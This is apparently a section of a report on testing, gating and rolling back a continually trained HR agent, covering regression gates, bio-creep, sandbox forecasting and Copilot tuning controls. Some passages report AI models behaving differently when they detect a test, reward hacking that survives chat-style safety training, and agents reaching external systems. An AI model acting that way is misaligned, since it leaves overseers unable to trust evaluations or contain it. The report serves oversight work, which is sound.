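Suppose Wexcombe tests its tuned agent for leave errors, refusals and honesty, and is satisfied with the results. Those results apply only to the checkpoint it tested. The next training run produces different weights, so the company has to check whether the new version is worse before 6,000 employees use it. If a problem shows up only after release, the company also needs a way to restore the earlier version.

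### What a regression gate can detect

Under a regression gate, a company deploys a new checkpoint only if it scores about as well as the current one on a set of tests. Cursor applies one in each five-hour training cycle. Jackson and colleagues describe the condition as "no significant regressions" but don't say how large a drop counts as significant.

A test score is only an estimate of how often the agent succeeds. If its true pass rate is *p* and it takes *n* independent tests, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the score, is

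√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A 90% pass rate on 500 tests has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. When two checkpoints are tested in independent runs, the difference between their scores includes the chance error of both, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or 1.9 points. Suppose Wexcombe's gate blocks any checkpoint that scores more than three points below the current one.

| True change in pass rate | Chance that the gate blocks the checkpoint |
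|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Half a point worse | 9% |
| Two points worse | 29% |
| Five points worse | 82% |

The gate treats a half-point loss almost the same as no loss. Blocking every measured drop wouldn't help much, because the gate would then reject 58% of checkpoints that were half a point worse and 48% of those that were just as good.

Wexcombe would need about 45,000 test cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point loss while keeping false alarms to 5%. If the agent writes 3,000 tokens per case, one test would produce 4.5 times as much text as a training run of 10,000 attempts. Microsoft advises Foundry customers to measure an agent's starting performance on 10 to 100 examples before reinforcement fine-tuning. A sample that size is enough to show a large improvement, but at a 90% pass rate the standard error is 3 points with 100 examples and over 9 points with 10.

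Wexcombe can measure the difference between the two checkpoints more precisely with the same tests by comparing results case by case, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Most leave requests are easy for both checkpoints or hard for both, so they don't help distinguish the two. If only 4% of cases pass with one checkpoint and fail with the other, the standard error of the difference falls from 1.9 points to 0.9, and about 10,000 cases would be enough to detect the half-point loss.

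The agent's randomness is harder to deal with. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models, warns that two evaluations of one unchanged model can differ by more than the published gap between two competing models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this variation between runs is typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions. Averaging several runs of each question can therefore reveal differences several times smaller than a single run can. Wexcombe has few leave cases but could run each one ten times. It must not count these runs as 5,000 independent cases, because ten attempts at one ticket give little information about other tickets.

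An overall score can also hide a decline for one group. If 25 of the 500 cases concern part-time staff and the new version fails five more of them, the overall pass rate drops by one percentage point, while the pass rate for part-time staff drops by 20 points.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) found the same problem in tests of safety behaviour. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, so he knew which versions should have changed most. He then asked the models about behaviour such as accepting shutdown or taking more access than a task needs. To measure chance variation, he also compared two samples from the same unchanged model. The method reliably detected shifts of a few points, but a single score across all the questions would have missed the change, which was concentrated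 in particular kinds of behaviour. Most of the noise came from the tested model rather than the AI judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

One of Kaplan's models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice until more than three quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. If Wexcombe tested its agent with reasoning on in May and shortened the reasoning in June to save money, the May results might no longer apply. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning on and off. He caused the drift deliberately and used only two models, so the size of the effect in an ordinary company agent is unknown.

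### Small losses that add up

Suppose Wexcombe could measure performance perfectly and allowed each release to be half a percentage point worse than the one before. At four releases a day, it would make 120 releases in 30 days, which could lower performance by a total of 60 points. An agent that started at 90% could end the month at 30% without failing the gate. This is the worst case, and in practice some releases would be better than the last, but the rule would not prevent a steady decline.

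Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep, in which each new drug is only slightly worse than the one it is compared with. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied it in medical software that keeps learning. They count an update as acceptable if no measure of performance falls by more than a set margin and at least one improves. Under this rule, Wexcombe's agent could still get a little faster with every release while refusing slightly fewer harmful requests each time.

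The simplest fix is to compare every new version with a fixed reference, such as the checkpoint Wexcombe tested most thoroughly in January. The half-point allowance then covers the whole year instead of one release. A growing loss also becomes easier to detect. An agent five points below the reference has an 18% chance of passing the three-point gate once, but only about a 0.1% chance of passing four times in a row if each test uses new cases.

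Comparing each update with a fixed reference still allows the agent to lose its later gains. If it improves from 90% in January to 96% by June and falls back to 90% by September, it passes every comparison with January. Feng and colleagues found in simulations that bio-creep regularly occurred under simple policies without guaranteed error rates. They propose policies that compare updates with earlier approved versions and limit the expected number of bad approvals over the whole sequence. These policies controlled bio-creep without greatly reducing approvals of good updates, but in the simulations the patients and the source of data stayed the same.

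The repair has drawbacks. Wexcombe must keep the January version working and run it on every new set of tests, which doubles the number of attempts. It may lose the reference altogether if a supplier retires the base model. Once the carry-over limit rises from five days to eight, the January version will fail the cases that test the new limit, so an agent can score higher than it even after getting worse at everything else. HR would then have to choose a new reference and test it as thoroughly as the old one.

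Chan warns in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that models may also overfit to evaluations that developers repeat, especially if the results become part of the learning signal. Wexcombe could hold back some test cases and use them only a few times a year. Chan also suggests metamorphic testing, which checks that an answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, an employee should get the same carry-over decision on a Monday as on a Friday. This is true whether the limit is five days or eight, so the test remains valid when the policy changes. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied such methods to continual learning and that they probably aren't sufficient alone.

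She also considers a scenario in which every large company has a model that updates every minute. With 500 tests per update, Wexcombe's agent would make 720,000 test attempts and write about 2.2 billion tokens a day, which is 120 times what it writes for employees in a week.

### Testing a whole course of learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how an agent could change as it learns, whereas a gate tests only its current version. They accept that a company should ideally test after every update, but consider this infeasible for general-purpose systems that learn often and separately for each user. Wexcombe's agent is easier to test because all its users share one agent, and Cursor shows that at least some testing of every release is possible.

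One proposal is to place a copy of the system in a sandbox, where it learns over many simulated sessions. Evaluators can write the inputs themselves, use simulated people who react to the system, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals, they pause the learning and test what the system can do and what it tends to do. Many such runs would show which kinds of behaviour ordinary use can produce, and how much effort an attacker would need to produce something worse.

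Wexcombe could have found the faulty leave shortcut by simulating many rounds of training. Each round raised the shortcut's share of answers only slightly, so a comparison with the previous round would have missed it, but after 55 simulated rounds it would account for half the answers. The result depends on how closely the simulated HR officers match the real ones. If the simulated officers accepted 92.5% of shortcut answers instead of the real officers' 95%, the shortcut would reach only 19% of answers after 55 rounds, and Wexcombe might decide it was safe to continue.

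Pacchiardi and colleagues would also use the sandbox records to train a predictive monitor, a program that forecasts the agent's later behaviour from its current state and upcoming interactions. They acknowledge that these forecasts might fail for the same reason long-range weather forecasts do, which is that in a chaotic system a small initial difference *d* grows to roughly *d* × *e*<sup>*λt*</sup> after *t* updates, where *λ* is the growth rate. If *λ* were 0.5, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend a reliable forecast by fewer than five updates. An agent might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and even if every sandbox run ended well, the tests could have missed the inputs that lead to a bad pattern.

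They therefore want developers to choose learning methods that make prediction easier. One option is an update rule that makes slightly different versions of an agent converge. Another is to stop an agent from learning beyond the period for which forecasts are reliable. A circuit-breaker could also pause or reverse learning when the monitor can no longer track the agent.

Almost all of this is still a proposal. The forecasting example they cite predicts how a model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its context, while its weights stay fixed. In the closest experiment on weights, Shao and colleagues ran a safety test every ten training steps. They measured a gradual decline but did not try to predict it.

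Some AI safety researchers have suggested a more direct limit. A company would keep the last fully tested checkpoint running beside the learning agent, and the checkpoint would take over the writing whenever the agent's output diverged too far from what the checkpoint would have written. The agent could then depart from tested behaviour for only a limited number of words, ideally where its new knowledge was most useful. The researchers also suggest making the most safety-critical changes in the written instructions, where people can read them, and using weight training for the rest. They offer both ideas as starting points and have no results for either.

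### Behaviour in tests and behaviour at work

All of these methods assume that an agent behaves in a test as it does at work. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2 at Cursor, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one. He says it then behaves differently in the simulation, using tricks that earn a better reward there. He gives no figures for how often this happens.

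Training can produce this difference without the agent planning it. Details such as invented names or an unusually tidy database are part of the model's input, so training can link a habit to them, just as Williams and Carroll's model learned to treat 2% of its users differently. At Wexcombe, an agent might check every balance in the practice database but not in the real one, or the reverse.

Kaplan tested for this because his questions were recognisably test-like. The ones that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others, but he could not rule out an effect. He also cites Anthropic's study of reward hacking, in which further safety training with chat-style prompts made the model look well behaved in chat tests, but it continued to misbehave when it acted as an agent. Wexcombe should therefore test the agent with its real harness and tools, not only by asking it questions.

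The company could also run a new checkpoint on real requests without letting it act, and have HR compare its proposed tool calls with those of the current version. If the new version looks up the balance in 99% of practice cases but only 90% of real ones, the practice results overstate its reliability.

Realistic tests need reliable isolation. In 2026, agents that AI laboratories were training or testing reached external systems, so a company has to verify for itself that its training environment is isolated rather than rely on a supplier's description.

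### What a company needs in order to go back

Wexcombe can return to an earlier version only if it has kept a copy. Composer 2's base model occupies about a terabyte, so 120 full copies would need about 120 terabytes. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for the training, says the change from one training step to the next can be about 20 times smaller than the full model. A company can therefore store one full copy and a series of these changes. Wexcombe's LoRA adapters would be smaller still. Each saved version should include the instructions, tool descriptions and harness that the company tested with those weights, because the same weights can behave differently with other instructions.

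The company also needs data lineage, a record of which tickets, ratings and grader produced each checkpoint and which earlier checkpoint it started from. Suppose payroll discovers a bad batch of training examples after six weeks. At four releases a day, 168 later versions may descend from the affected one, and Wexcombe would lose six weeks of learning if it rolled back to before the bad batch. The record has to cover copies too, because Microsoft lets Foundry customers copy a checkpoint to another region or subscription, and deleting the original doesn't affect the copy. A faulty model, or one that contains data an employee has asked the company to erase, could therefore survive as a copy.

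In a staged release, a small group uses the new version first, which limits the harm a faulty version can do. If 5% of Wexcombe's employees tried a version for a week, they would have about 300 conversations with it. A fault that affects one conversation in 100 would have a 95% chance of occurring at least once, though someone would still have to notice it. With four releases a day, the same group would have only about 11 conversations with each version, and the chance of the fault occurring would fall to 10%. Cursor has enough users to test versions that last a few hours, but Wexcombe doesn't.

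A stopping rule states in advance when the company will withdraw the agent, so that nobody has to argue about it during an incident. Suppose payroll normally reverses 1% of the agent's bookings. Wexcombe could check 200 bookings a week and block the agent if payroll had reversed six or more. An agent with the normal 1% rate would trigger this rule in 1.6% of weeks, or less than once a year on average. If the true rate rose to 4%, the rule would have an 81% chance of blocking the agent in any given week. But when a payroll correction takes six weeks to arrive, the rule will also be six weeks late, so the company needs faster checks too, such as comparing a few replies with the leave database each day.

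Customers using reinforcement fine-tuning in Microsoft's Foundry could previously evaluate a model only after the whole run. Microsoft has since added automatic evaluation of each checkpoint during the run, which lets a company stop a bad run before anyone uses the result.

### Switching off tuning in Copilot

An administrator may try to stop a misbehaving tuned agent by turning off tuning, but Microsoft's guide to Copilot Tuning (May 2026 version) contradicts itself on whether this makes tuned agents unavailable. The setting's description says that it blocks new tuning and stops people from using tuned agents until someone turns tuning back on. However, the guide's table of scenarios lists tuned agents as available while tuning is off. A later passage agrees with the table and adds that "No rollback occurs", meaning that agents don't return to an earlier state.

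The table and the later passage probably describe what happens, because they are more detailed and give Microsoft's reason, which is to avoid disrupting existing work. But the guide also suggests disabling tuning in response to a security or compliance concern, and an administrator who did so could easily believe that the agent had stopped. Wexcombe should try the setting on a harmless agent before it needs it. To stop one agent immediately, an administrator should block it rather than delete it, because deletion would also remove the model and snapshot that HR needs to investigate the fault.

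Microsoft's pause in tuning, announced in the notice that itelio reposted, left these agents in a similar position. Until the new version arrived, a company could block or delete a faulty agent but could not repair its weights.

Microsoft's launch post for Frontier Tuning describes neither a regression gate nor a way to roll back. Microsoft may provide both through the engineers who work with preview customers, so a customer should ask before the first run.

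### What restoring the weights leaves in place

Suppose a faulty checkpoint refuses valid carry-over requests for two weeks before Wexcombe restores the previous one. The old weights will handle the next request correctly, but the refusals are still in the leave database. Some employees will have cancelled holidays, and managers will have planned shifts around the wrong dates. HR has to find each case, correct the record and contact the employee. This is much faster if the logs record which checkpoint made each tool call.

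The agent may also have written "part-time staff can't carry over leave" in its shared memory, where the restored version will read it. The company would then run old weights with a newer memory, a combination it has never tested. The company must also clean or restore the memory, remove the affected tickets from the next training set, and check whether another agent, such as payroll's, has already learned from them.

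Some actions cannot be undone. If the agent emails an employee's diagnosis to the wrong manager, restoring an earlier checkpoint will not make the diagnosis private again. For such actions, requiring approval beforehand is more useful than rolling back quickly afterwards.

### Three schedules for the HR agent

Wexcombe could update the agent's weights continuously, release a tested version each month, or keep the weights fixed and change only the agent's instructions, documents and skills. The table assumes 500 test cases, run on both the new version and a fixed reference. For the monthly release, each case is run ten times.

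| | Four weight updates a day | Monthly tested releases | Fixed weights, edited context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of improvement | Hours in principle, but each version has only about 214 conversations to learn from | About a month | The same day for a new rule; little help where the model lacks the skill |
| Testing burden | 120,000 attempts a month, with one run per case | 10,000 attempts a month, with ten runs per case | A test for each edit and each change of base model |
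| Harm that users report at once | Visible within hours, but hard to trace to one version | Visible within days, during the staged release | Visible within days, and often traceable to an edit |
| Harm that payroll finds after six weeks | Up to 168 versions later | One or two releases later | After any edits made since, which HR can read and undo |

Continuous updates would suit Wexcombe badly. Compared with monthly releases, it would have to run twelve times as many test attempts and would learn less from each test. HR also mostly lacks the fast feedback that makes the method work at Cursor. Cassano expects even Cursor to lengthen its cycle eventually, as its agents take on longer tasks.

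Monthly releases allow time for repeated tests, a staged release and a human decision. The payroll delay is again a problem, because HR would approve April's version before seeing all the results from March's. Releasing every two months would fix this with little downside, because leave rules rarely change fast enough to require more frequent weight updates, and a new rule can go into a document until the next release.

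An agent with fixed weights needs the least testing, but its performance and behaviour can still change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that locked medical algorithms can get worse as patients and clinical practice change, and an HR agent can similarly fall behind when the company changes its contracts. The supplier may also replace the model. In another notice that itelio reposted, Microsoft gave Copilot Studio customers from 30 April to 30 May 2026 to test their agents before it automatically moved them from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a newer version. Customers could postpone the move once, by 30 days. If the agent writes its own memory after every conversation, its behaviour can also change continuously while its weights stay fixed, as in Shao and colleagues' experiments. The low testing burden in the table applies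 only if HR approves each edit.

Microsoft's advice for Copilot Tuning is to adjust an agent's context first, then its tools, and its model last. Under that advice, Wexcombe would start with fixed weights and schedule a tested release only if the same failure kept recurring after HR had corrected the instructions.
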